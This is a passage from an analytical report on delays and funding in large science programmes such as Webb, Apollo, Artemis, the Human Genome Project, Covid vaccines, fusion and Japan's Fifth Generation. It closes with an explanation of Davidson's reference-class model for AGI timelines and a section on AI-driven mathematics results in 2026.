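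New technology was the main difficulty in the early years. NASA chose the main contractor in 2002, and for the next six years engineers struggled with several technologies that took longer to develop than planned. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA for part of this time, noted that the project was underfunded then, so more money might have shortened this stage too.

NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010), by a panel under the engineer John Casani, blames the telescope's later delays on budgeting and management. It traces them to July 2008, when NASA committed itself to a cost and a launch date. Senior managers believed they had a 70% chance of launching by June 2014 for nearly $5 billion, but the panel concluded that they had no chance.

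The 2008 budget did not cover problems that the project's staff already knew about. Its reserve for 2009 was 17% of planned spending, although the NASA centre that ran the project required 25%. The reserves for 2011 to 2013 were above 90%, but they came too late to prevent much of the damage. NASA's own independent estimators had put the cost about half a billion dollars above the approved figure.

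To stay within each year's limit, managers postponed work. The panel found that postponed work typically cost two to three times as much, because other tasks depended on it. In 2008 managers postponed between $50 million and $70 million of work. If they postpone $60 million of work, its cost doubles, and the next year's budget stays the same, they have to postpone $120 million of other work that year and $240 million the year after. A yearly limit can cause a longer delay than C/B suggests, because postponing work also raises C.

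Casani's panel thought Webb could launch in September 2015 for about $6.5 billion if it got roughly $250 million extra in each of 2011 and 2012. Less than a year later, NASA approved a new plan with a launch in October 2018 and a cost of $8.8 billion, according to House Science Committee (2011).

NASA missed that date mainly because of problems during assembly and testing. In March 2018 agency officials blamed "avoidable errors" by the contractor, Northrop Grumman, as SpacePolicyOnline's *JWST Independent Review Board Gets Down to Work* reported. In one case technicians cleaned the telescope's thruster valves with the wrong solvent. A second review board, led by the retired aerospace executive Tom Young, recommended a launch in March 2021, a delay of 29 months.

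Young (2018) gave Congress five causes: human errors, faults embedded in the hardware, inexperience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism and the complexity of the system. Using the wrong solvent was a workmanship error. Inexperience with the sunshield belongs under new technology, although workmanship errors and new technology overlap, since workers make more mistakes on something that nobody has built before.

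The 29-month delay added about $1 billion to the cost. Young said that each day of delay cost about $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). At that rate, the length of the delay accounts for almost $900 million of the increase.

### The four instruments compared

| Cause | LHC | SSC | ITER | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | Magnet development before approval | A wider beam opening, which added $1 billion | First-of-a-kind parts harder to make than expected | Slow development from 2002 to 2008 |
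| Production and workmanship | Late parts, then a faulty joint | Little evidence, since most of it was never built | Cracked pipes and distorted sectors, about three years | Errors in assembly and testing, part of a 29-month delay |
| Yearly funding | About five years, partly because of higher costs | Cancelled in an annual vote | Not clearly a main cause | Postponed work at two to three times the cost |
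| Coordination | Six months of negotiation in 1994 | Conflict between physicists and officials | Split contracts and constant renegotiation | Weak oversight of the project and its contractor |
| Unrealistic plans | No contingency | About $1.1 billion left out | Schedules too optimistic in 2016 and earlier | A 2008 budget with no chance of success |

All four programmes had unrealistic plans, but the plans did different amounts of harm. ITER's optimistic schedule made the project look further behind than it otherwise would have, without necessarily slowing the work. Webb's low budget did slow the work, because managers kept postponing tasks they could not pay for. The SSC's low early cost estimate helped it win approval, then gave opponents a reason to cancel it.

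New technology delayed these instruments mostly in their early years. The worst late faults were in fairly ordinary parts: an electrical joint at CERN, cooling pipes at ITER and thruster valves on Webb. They caused long delays because engineers found them after assembly, when repairs meant taking the machine apart while other work waited. More money per year would not have made these repairs much faster, but spending more on inspection and tests before assembly might have avoided some of them.

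### How far to trust the official reviews

Much of this evidence comes from reviews that governments ordered to find out who was responsible. CERN's council set up the external review of 2002, which put the blame squarely on the laboratory's managers. The managers had failed to track costs well, but the council had frozen and cut their budget and approved a plan without contingency. Its member governments had little reason to pay for a report that criticised those decisions. CERN's staff also criticised the managers, but they wanted the member states to help pay.

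The 2010 Webb panel worked for about two months and concentrated on what happened after the 2008 commitment. Its finding that technology was not to blame therefore doesn't cover the six earlier years when new technology had caused the most trouble. The panel warned that testing remained a major uncertainty and admitted that it had no time for a full independent cost estimate. Webb launched more than six years after the date the panel considered achievable, so better budgeting was not enough to keep the project on schedule.

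Reviewers can document a missing reserve or an ignored warning, but they can't rerun the project under different managers. They also tend to recommend changes their clients have the power to make. Madia's team could get ITER's director-general replaced, whereas moving control of the contracts to one organisation would have needed the consent of seven members. And governments rarely investigate a project that finishes on time, even though its budget may have been as optimistic and its lines of authority as confused.

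## When more money shortens a programme

CERN could probably have finished the LHC several years sooner with a larger yearly budget. By 1994 its engineers had working magnets and mainly needed money to make more than a thousand of them. A larger budget helps less when nobody has a working design. Five efforts started with very different amounts of knowledge: the American Moon programmes, the sequencing of the human genome, the Covid-19 vaccines, fusion power and a Japanese project to build intelligent computers.

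### Apollo's early surge

When President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, only one American had been in space, for 15 minutes. Some scientists worried that astronauts would sink into the lunar surface (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). But engineers understood rockets and orbits, and a contractor was already developing the engine for the Moon rocket's first stage. More engineers, factories and test flights would solve most of the remaining problems.

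Apollo's funding came early in the programme. These yearly figures, from Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*, are not adjusted for inflation and are for fiscal years, which then ran from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Apollo spending, $ million | Part spent on building facilities, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 57 | 0 |
| 1961 | 299 | 53 |
| 1962 | 881 | 252 |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 561 |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 638 |
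| 1965 | 3,197 | 215 |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 29 |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 45 |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 21 |
| 1969 | 2,454 | 0 |
| 1970–73 | 4,001 | 0 |

Spending on Apollo rose more than tenfold in three years. By mid-1964, five years before the Moon landing, NASA had spent 83% of the money for facilities but only 29% of the programme's total cost up to the landing. Its own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964.

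NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at 4.4% in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a history of the programme, gives 5.3% for 1965, probably because it uses an older definition of the budget that left out trust funds such as Social Security. Apollo and related programmes took about three fifths of NASA's money, so Apollo peaked at a little under 3% of the federal budget.

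NASA's choice of lunar orbit rendezvous in July 1962 was one of the decisions that saved the most time, and it cost very little. The main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a light lander took two astronauts down and back. The fuel and heat shield for the trip home never had to land, so one Saturn V could carry everything. The alternatives were to land a whole spaceship on the Moon, which would have needed a much larger rocket, or to assemble a ship in Earth orbit from two launches.

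This choice let contractors build the rocket, the capsule and the lander at the same time. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, March 2026* (2026) credits the early decision with freeing the contractors to concentrate on engineering. NASA had less need for parallel approaches than the Manhattan Project, whose managers had kept several routes open because nobody could predict which would work. NASA could compare its routes largely by calculating their weights.

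Another shortcut was all-up testing, which the Air Force had used on its Minuteman missile. Rocket engineers normally flew a first stage with dummy stages on top and added real ones later. In October 1963 Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, told NASA's engineers to fly the complete Saturn V and spacecraft from the first test. This saved several months or more, according to an introduction to the memo. According to a NASA history quoted in The Independent, a landing "could not have taken place as early as 1969" without all-up testing. Both can be right, because a delay of about six months would have pushed the July 1969 landing into 1970.

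The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second had serious engine trouble the following April, yet NASA put astronauts on the third, for Apollo 8. The lunar lander was late, so in August 1968 managers decided to send the mission around the Moon without it. Apollo 8 launched 134 days later, according to a list of fast projects by the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison.

Apollo's worst setback was a fire on 27 January 1967, which killed three astronauts in their capsule during a ground test. Engineers redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the mix of gases used in the cabin at launch. The first crewed flight slipped about 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968. The Moon landing was probably delayed by less than that, because tests of the rocket continued and the lander did not carry a crew until March 1969.

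Apollo's yearly spending fell by 11% in fiscal 1968, after the fire, so the redesign seems to have delayed the programme more than it raised its cost. Money could speed up the work, but it did not ensure that the work was done carefully. Investigators blamed the fire on poor engineering and quality control, which suggests that haste may have contributed.

Congress also protected Apollo from later cuts. It cut $517 million from NASA's request for fiscal 1968, but Apollo suffered little compared with some other federal programmes, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions. NASA instead postponed projects planned for after the landings.

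### Artemis on a flatter budget

Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, will take at least ten years to reach a first landing, counted from the presidential directive that began it in December 2017. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech. Missing knowledge cannot explain the difference, because Artemis has a similar first goal to Apollo's and far more knowledge to draw on.

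Money is a plausible explanation for why Artemis has taken longer than Apollo. In 2025 prices, Apollo peaked at about $42 billion a year, while Artemis has averaged about $6 billion. For most of its life, Artemis received a similar amount every year, whatever problems its engineers were working on. By Artemis's first attempt at a crewed launch, NASA had spent about $105 billion on the programme, including its rocket and capsule from the start of their development, according to The Planetary Society's *Apollo vs. Artemis Spending*. Apollo had cost about $290 billion by the first landing.

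The lander is the best evidence that too little money caused delay. In 2019 prices, Apollo's lander received $1.6 billion in its first full year and $5.4 billion three years later. The White House asked for $1 billion to start a new lander in fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2021, NASA requested more than $3 billion for landers, and Congress gave it $850 million. NASA had hoped to pay two companies to build competing landers but at first chose only SpaceX, partly because it could not afford both.

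Changes of plan have also caused delays. NASA began work on the Orion capsule in the mid-2000s, and its intended destination has since changed between the Moon, an asteroid and Mars. In 2019 the White House set 2024 as the date for a Moon landing. In early 2026 NASA cancelled an upgrade to the rocket, turned Artemis III from the planned first landing into a docking test in Earth orbit, and moved the landing to Artemis IV (Chandra, 2026, *Artemis Rewritten*). The Space Review describes moving the landing as partly pragmatic, since neither SpaceX nor Blue Origin could have had a lander ready for a crew in 2027.

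NASA was then aiming to land in early 2028. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) reported that by October the target was the end of that year. The docking test was due in the summer of 2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA had still not chosen between the two companies' landers. It planned to wait until testing showed which was better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

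NASA administrator Jared Isaacman blames institutional inertia and misplaced priorities. In a speech published by Cowing (2026) as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he called it a delusion that "more time, more money, and flying less" make the work safer or more achievable, but he acknowledged that Apollo had "extraordinary national resources". Isaacman was defending his own reforms, and Dreier, who stresses the budget, works for a group that campaigns for space funding.

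The two explanations fit together because a flat budget stretched the work over many years, during which new presidents could change the destination and NASA kept paying for the staff and facilities of its rocket and capsule. More money in 2020 would probably have made the lander ready sooner, but more money for a rocket whose purpose kept changing might have saved little time.

### Cheaper sequencing and a rival

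When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its method for reading DNA worked but was far too expensive. Reading one letter to the final standard cost roughly $10, so reading the genome's approximately three billion letters would have cost $30 billion, ten times the project's budget. By the end, the price was closer to ten cents a letter, or about $300 million for the genome.

The project's managers therefore had good reason to wait. They spent the early years mapping the chromosomes, sequencing smaller genomes such as yeast's and developing better sequencing machines. By 1998, halfway through the planned 15 years, the laboratories had finished less than a tenth of the human sequence.

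The ABI 3700 sequencing machine reached the market at about that time. Older machines sorted DNA fragments in a flat slab of gel that a technician had to pour and load by hand. The new one used 96 very thin tubes and loaded its own samples, so it could run day and night with little attention. The laboratories could split the genome into pieces and run many machines at once, so they could easily speed up the work by buying more machines.

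In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and the parent company of the machine's manufacturer announced a rival private firm, later named Celera. Venter promised to sequence the genome in three years. He planned to break it into random fragments, read them and have computers fit them together from their overlaps. The public project first mapped the positions of large pieces of the genome and then sequenced each piece, which was slower but made assembly easier.

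The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the sequencing, sharply increased its contribution within days. In autumn 1998 the American leaders of the project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, with a rough draft due by the end of 2001. A few months later they moved the draft's due date to spring 2000. The public laboratories raised coverage of the genome from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly 15 months. At their fastest they read about 1,000 letters a second, enough to cover the genome once in about 35 days, but they needed several passes to correct errors and join the fragments.

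Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000. Competition very likely sped up the public draft, since the managers brought its date forward twice within a year of Venter's announcement. Its effect on completion in 2003 is less certain, because the new machines arrived in the same period and the managers might have chosen an earlier date without a rival. Celera also used the sequence that the public laboratories released every day, so it was not a fully independent competitor.

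In the Human Genome Project, the order of spending mattered as much as the amount. If the project had spent its whole budget on reading human DNA in 1990, it would have covered a tenth of the genome. It got much more for its money by improving the tools first.

### Three days of design and nine months of trials

Moderna, an American biotechnology company, needed three days to settle the final sequence of its Covid-19 vaccine. These are the steps up to the first result on whether it worked, using dates from Collison:

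| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the virus's genome to final vaccine sequence | 10–13 January | 3 |
| Manufacture of the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 |
| Shipment for the first trial | 7–24 February | 17 |
| Trials and regulatory work, up to the first efficacy result | 24 February–16 November | 266 |
| **Total** | | **311** |

The last step took 86% of the time. If Moderna had designed the vaccine instantly, the result would have come only three days sooner.

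Trials of this kind have waits that money cannot remove. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. They then had to wait for enough people to catch the virus. The first analysis used 95 cases, 90 of them in people who had received a placebo. The American regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose.

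Money could shorten the wait for infections by paying for more volunteers. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000, and a trial half that size would have needed roughly twice as long to collect 95 cases after the first six weeks. High infection rates in late 2020 also shortened the wait, and the same trial could have taken much longer in a country with few infections.

Companies and governments also ran stages of the work at the same time. Moderna began its second phase of trials before the first had ended, and started the main trial in July 2020 while researchers were still following earlier volunteers. Its factories were already making the vaccine. In August the US government agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, without knowing whether they would work.

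Paying for manufacture early meant people got the vaccine sooner after the trial result, though it did not bring the result itself forward. Regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December, and vaccination began within days. A company spending its own money would normally wait for good trial results before building up production on that scale, and the wait could have added months. If the vaccine had failed, the government would have paid for useless doses.

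The government backed six vaccines based on different technologies. Two of them, Moderna's and one from Pfizer and BioNTech, were in use in the United States by the end of 2020. The vaccine from Sanofi and GSK produced too weak an immune response in older people and needed more work. In Nelson's terms, parallel approaches were worth paying for because another month of the pandemic cost far more than backing another vaccine.

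The three days of design depended on many years of research. In 2005, 15 years before Moderna finished its vaccine, the biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule the vaccine uses, so that it provoked less inflammation. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles to carry it into cells. Work on MERS, a related disease discovered in 2012, showed how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna itself was founded in 2010.

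The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much earlier knowledge matters. When American officials announced the cause of AIDS in 1984, the health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades and billions of dollars later, there was still no licensed vaccine, mainly because HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells. Governments and charities paid for large trials of several candidates, but none protected people well enough to be used.

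### A timetable for fusion

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) estimated what it would cost to bring a demonstration fusion power plant into first operation by different dates. It set out five levels of funding, which it called Logics.

| Level of funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, $ billion in 1978 prices |
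|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | perhaps never | no total |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | around 1990 | 20.1 |

Up to a point, the faster schedules were cheaper. Moving from level II to level IV would save 12 years and $1.4 billion, because the programme would pay its running costs for fewer years. Saving another three years would cost an extra $5.4 billion. Peck and Scherer drew a time–cost curve of the same shape for weapons, although the one here comes from planners' assumptions rather than finished projects.

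The government never paid for the faster schedules. Spending on magnetic fusion peaked at about $470 million in fiscal 1984, or about $300 million in 1978 prices. Level III required about $650 million that year, and even level II required $413 million. In 1995 Congress gave the programme 40% less than the Energy Department had requested and told it to expect flat budgets at best, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. The fiscal 1996 budget was about $240 million, roughly an eighth of the level III figure after inflation.

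Supporters of fusion often cite this plan as proof that progress was slow because government funding was low. The record fits that claim. ERDA warned that level I might never produce a power plant, spending stayed closer to that level than to the faster ones, and no plant was built.

But ERDA's dates also depended on physics results. With aggressive funding, its main design could lead to a demonstration plant in 1995 if results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If they were poor, managers would reassess the whole approach. The results could therefore move the date by ten years, more than the seven years between levels II and III.

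The fusion machines of 1976 were far from a working reactor. Their fuel reached temperatures of 0.5 to 1.5 keV, while a reactor would need about 10 keV. Particle beams heated the fuel with about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need around 100. ERDA also expected heat to escape differently at higher temperatures, but had not yet tested how large the difference would be.

When physicists heated the fuel with more powerful beams, it held its heat less well, which was a serious problem. In 1982 a German team unexpectedly found a way of running its machine that roughly doubled how long the heat stayed in. Nobody could have scheduled that discovery, but physicists might have made it sooner if they had had more machines.

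ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union did most of the rest, and none of them built a demonstration plant either, so American budget cuts can't by themselves explain why nobody built one. But nobody ran a programme at the level III budget, so this doesn't prove that the money would have been wasted.

Lack of urgency probably explains much of the low spending. GAO (1979) told Congress not to look to fusion for the country's near- or mid-term energy needs. After oil prices fell in the 1980s, the *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) tied fusion's timetable to progress in other areas of energy rather than to a fixed date. Neither position was unreasonable, since nobody knew whether fusion would ever be cheap.

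### Thirteen years from completion to ignition

The National Ignition Facility, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, is a useful test of the claim that money was fusion's main problem, because the government paid for the whole machine. Its 192 laser beams crush a small capsule of fuel until the fuel fuses. Livermore completed it in March 2009 for about $3.5 billion. The main aim was ignition, or getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered to the target.

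Livermore's scientists planned to achieve this by the end of September 2012, and their simulations predicted that they would. They missed the date. The capsule did not collapse evenly, small flaws grew during the collapse, and the laser light did not heat the capsule's container as the simulations had predicted. They changed the capsule, the container and the laser pulse over many experiments, and on 5 December 2022 they got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

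Ignition came more than 13 years after the machine was completed and ten years after the target date, despite a large yearly budget. More money could have helped a little, since the ignition team shared the lasers with weapons researchers and could fire only a limited number of shots. But with twice as many shots, the team would still have had to work out why the capsules failed.

The laser facility's ten-year delay weakens the idea that a fully funded fusion programme would have kept to its dates, although it can't tell us how late the magnetic reactors in ERDA's plan would have been, because they are different machines. ITER, which uses magnets, is also years behind its original schedule, despite having ample money by the standards of earlier fusion projects. Low funding very probably slowed fusion down, but ERDA's 1998 date also depended on physics that nobody knew.

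### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The sponsors of Japan's Fifth Generation project knew least about how to reach their larger goals. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the project in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and increasingly dense chips. The new machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge, and the early plans included computers that could understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice.

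The researchers, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, from "Anna is Ben's mother" and "a mother is a parent", it can conclude that Anna is Ben's parent. The team planned to speed this up with special computers that had many processors working in parallel.

The government spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, over the ten years. The researchers met much of the narrower technical goal. They built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and wrote an operating system, programming languages, and test programs for jobs such as legal reasoning and chip design. The machines reached the lower end of the target range of 100 million to a billion logical steps a second. But companies did not adopt them, and computers that could converse or translate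 well were still far off in 1992.

Some of the competing explanations account only for the poor sales. Cheap general-purpose computers improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy special ones. The American companies that sold special computers for AI lost their market in the late 1980s for the same reason. This does not explain why the programs fell so far short of human language and common sense.

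Critics also blamed the commitment to logic programming and the project's organisation. Companies lent researchers for a few years at a time, so experienced people kept leaving. Fuchi's defenders answered that foreign observers had exaggerated the aims and that the official plan was mostly about parallel computing. The defence is partly fair, but the early plans did include machines that understood language.

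The United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Britain ran a smaller programme called Alvey. Both had different managers from Japan's programme and supported a wider range of methods, yet neither produced computers with general language ability or common sense. If management or logic programming had been the main obstacle, they should have done better. Several separately funded programmes stalled at about the same point, which strongly suggests that they lacked the necessary knowledge.

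Computers later became good at language through neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. In 1982, a larger budget could have paid for more logic machines, and perhaps for more research on neural networks, but no government could have bought the processing power and digital text that the later networks needed.

### Where money bought time

| Effort | What people knew at the start | What money sped up | What money could not remove |
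|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | How rockets and orbits work | Factories, hiring and work on several parts at once | The redesign after the fire |
| Human genome | A slow and expensive way to read DNA | Better machines, then many of them at once | Stretches that those machines could not read |
| Covid-19 vaccines | The virus's genome, the target protein and how to make the vaccine | Large trials and early manufacture | Waits for immunity and infections |
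| Fusion | The fuel and the temperature it needs | Construction of test machines | The search for ways to control the fuel |
| Fifth Generation | How to program logical rules | Parallel computers | The lack of a method for language and common sense |

Money saved the most time when people had a method that worked and could split the tasks between groups. It also had to arrive at the right moment. Apollo needed facilities years before it flew, and the vaccines needed factories before the trials ended. The genome project did better by waiting for cheaper machines. A stable goal also helped, because contractors could start on parts that would still be useful when they finished.

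Extra money shortened programmes much less when they had to wait for a result, such as an infection count or an explanation for a failed capsule. Sponsors could still pay for larger trials and more experiments, which improves the odds of getting a result soon. For fusion and the Fifth Generation, nobody could have calculated in advance how many experiments would be enough.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often more money shortens a programme. Collison's list of examples of "people quickly accomplishing ambitious things together" includes Apollo 8 and Moderna. He chose the projects because they were fast, so they cannot show how often a large budget leads to speed. Suppose 50 programmes get large budgets, 50 others get ordinary ones, and ten in each group finish quickly. The larger budgets did not make fast completion more common, but a writer looking for fast, expensive programmes would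 still find ten examples.

Writers who compare Apollo only with Artemis leave out two attempts to return to the Moon that never got there. President George H. W. Bush announced the first in 1989, but Congress did not support it after its estimated price reached $500 billion. President George W. Bush announced the second in 2004. The White House did not provide the promised money, and President Obama abandoned the plan after it fell behind schedule, according to The Planetary Society.

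The choice of examples can also make money look less useful than it is. Fusion and the Fifth Generation became well known partly because they disappointed people. A research programme that spent more, finished two years early and attracted no attention would appear on neither kind of list. Comparisons within one agency or field are better evidence, although even NASA's two Moon programmes differed in goals and political support as well as budget.

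## AI forecasts based on past programmes

Researchers have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, since a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field in 1956. It is possible to estimate when they will succeed without knowing how AI works, using how long they have been trying and how long other ambitious technologies took. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used this method to put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%. In November 2026, a group of forecasters who rely on measurements of AI gave a 35–65% chance that AI systems would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

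### One trial a year

Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n + 2). There were 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020, so the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

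The trouble is that the rule gives absurdly high odds at the start. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore chose a lower first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of trying. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is

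1/(N + n)

This version of the rule assumes one "virtual success". The forecaster begins as if N imaginary trials had taken place and one had succeeded, and each real failure then adds one to the number of trials. With more virtual successes, the forecaster learns more slowly from failure. After 100 failures, a yearly chance that started at 1/100 falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

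Davidson's central choice was N = 300. The chance for 2021 is then 1/364, the chance for 2022 (if 2021 fails) is 1/365, and so on up to 1/379 for 2036. The chance that all 16 years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure have little effect, since they only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Most of the pessimism comes from the choice of N. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years, or by 2255.

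| First-trial probability | Years to even odds, from the start | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The last column is for people who think serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The starting date matters much less than the first-trial probability.

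### Counting researchers and compute

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, because a year with ten researchers counts as much as a year with ten thousand. Davidson's second version of the model defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that people have spent on AI research. He calibrated it to agree with the first version if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. But the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. At that rate, trials come about 2.5 times as fast. The 64 years to 2020 count as roughly 160 years in the first version and the next 16 as roughly 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%.

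The third version counts 1% increases in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson therefore needed to know how much computation is worth compared with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings. He estimated that total research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

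Davidson also assumed that the price of compute would fall by a factor of 100 by 2036. The most expensive training run by 2020 had cost about $4.6 million, and he considered increases to $100 million and to $100 billion. These assumptions gave a chance of about 10%. It rose to 15% when he added rough estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution, and gave half the weight to a later start.

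He combined the versions by giving each a weight of 30%, with the remaining 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. A simple weighted average is 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or about 8%. His full calculation, which also adjusted the weights for the failures so far, gave the same figure, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the model, reports that the model's probability of AGI reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% after 2100.

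### Where the 1 in 300 came from

Davidson drew on four reference classes for AGI.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected per decade | below 1/100 |
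| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two past cases | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | A yearly chance of a solution of about 1/170 | about 1/170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. If AGI were typical of that class, with a 50% chance of being developed within 75 years, the first-trial probability would be 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 10%. But he warned that his list was biased because he had picked successful fields, and he used 1/300 as a conservative estimate partly to correct for this.

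The correction for failed attempts can be large. If, for every technology on the list, another field had tried just as hard and never succeeded, only about a quarter of all the attempts would have succeeded within 75 years. That implies a first-trial probability of about 1/226 and a 5% chance of AGI by 2036. Nobody knows the real number of failures, because people rarely write histories of technologies that never worked.

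The figure for mathematics has the best data behind it. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. Half were still unresolved after about 117 years, which corresponds to resolving about one in 170 open conjectures each year. This list is also selective. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make conjectures look easier than they are, but they may also remember the ones that were especially hard. Davidson gave this class the least weight because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

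He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

### Objections and replies

AGI may not belong to any useful reference class. The third class has only two members, and Davidson accepted that neither may have had an impact comparable to AGI's. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon, which would lead a forecaster to expect a wait of thousands of years.

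Davidson replied that several weak comparisons can together narrow the range of reasonable answers. Calling AGI unique doesn't remove the need for a starting estimate, and in Flyvbjerg's work, IT projects that managers thought were unique turned out to have precedents. Still, an existing warehouse software package is a much closer precedent for a new one than a vaccine or an aircraft is for AGI. Davidson used a wide range, and the lack of a close match is a good reason to do so.

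Research also isn't a series of equal trials, because a programme may have to complete several steps in order. Success is then practically impossible in the first year but may be quite likely in the year after the second-last step. Davidson tested models with several steps and found that, after a few decades, their yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of those given by his simple rule. This is because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one is left.

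That reply works only if one ignores the state of the technology, as Davidson deliberately did. He pointed out that the AI systems of the time were far less capable than AGI, so his figures for the next few years were too high. The same omission probably makes his figures too low now, because they don't account for what AI has learned to do since.

Another objection comes from the history of crash programmes. The compute version of Davidson's model assumes that each 1% increase in compute gives the same chance of success. But the Manhattan Project and Japan's Fifth Generation project suggest that money helps much less when researchers don't yet have a method that works. If AI still lacks an essential idea, a training run 100 times as large may bring AGI no closer.

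The best reply is that today's methods have kept working as companies have scaled them up. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would last through 2028: training models on more data, training them further by trial and error, giving them more compute when they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that all four had continued so far. This makes AI look more like genome sequencing in 1998, when laboratories could speed up by buying more machines. However, the geneticists knew roughly how much of the genome they had left to sequence, and nobody has a comparable figure for the work left to reach AGI.

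### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI pushed progress in mathematics above one of the historical rates that Davidson used. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

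At the old rate of one in 170 a year, about 0.3 problems on a list of 100 open problems would be solved in six months. The actual number was more than 100 times as high.

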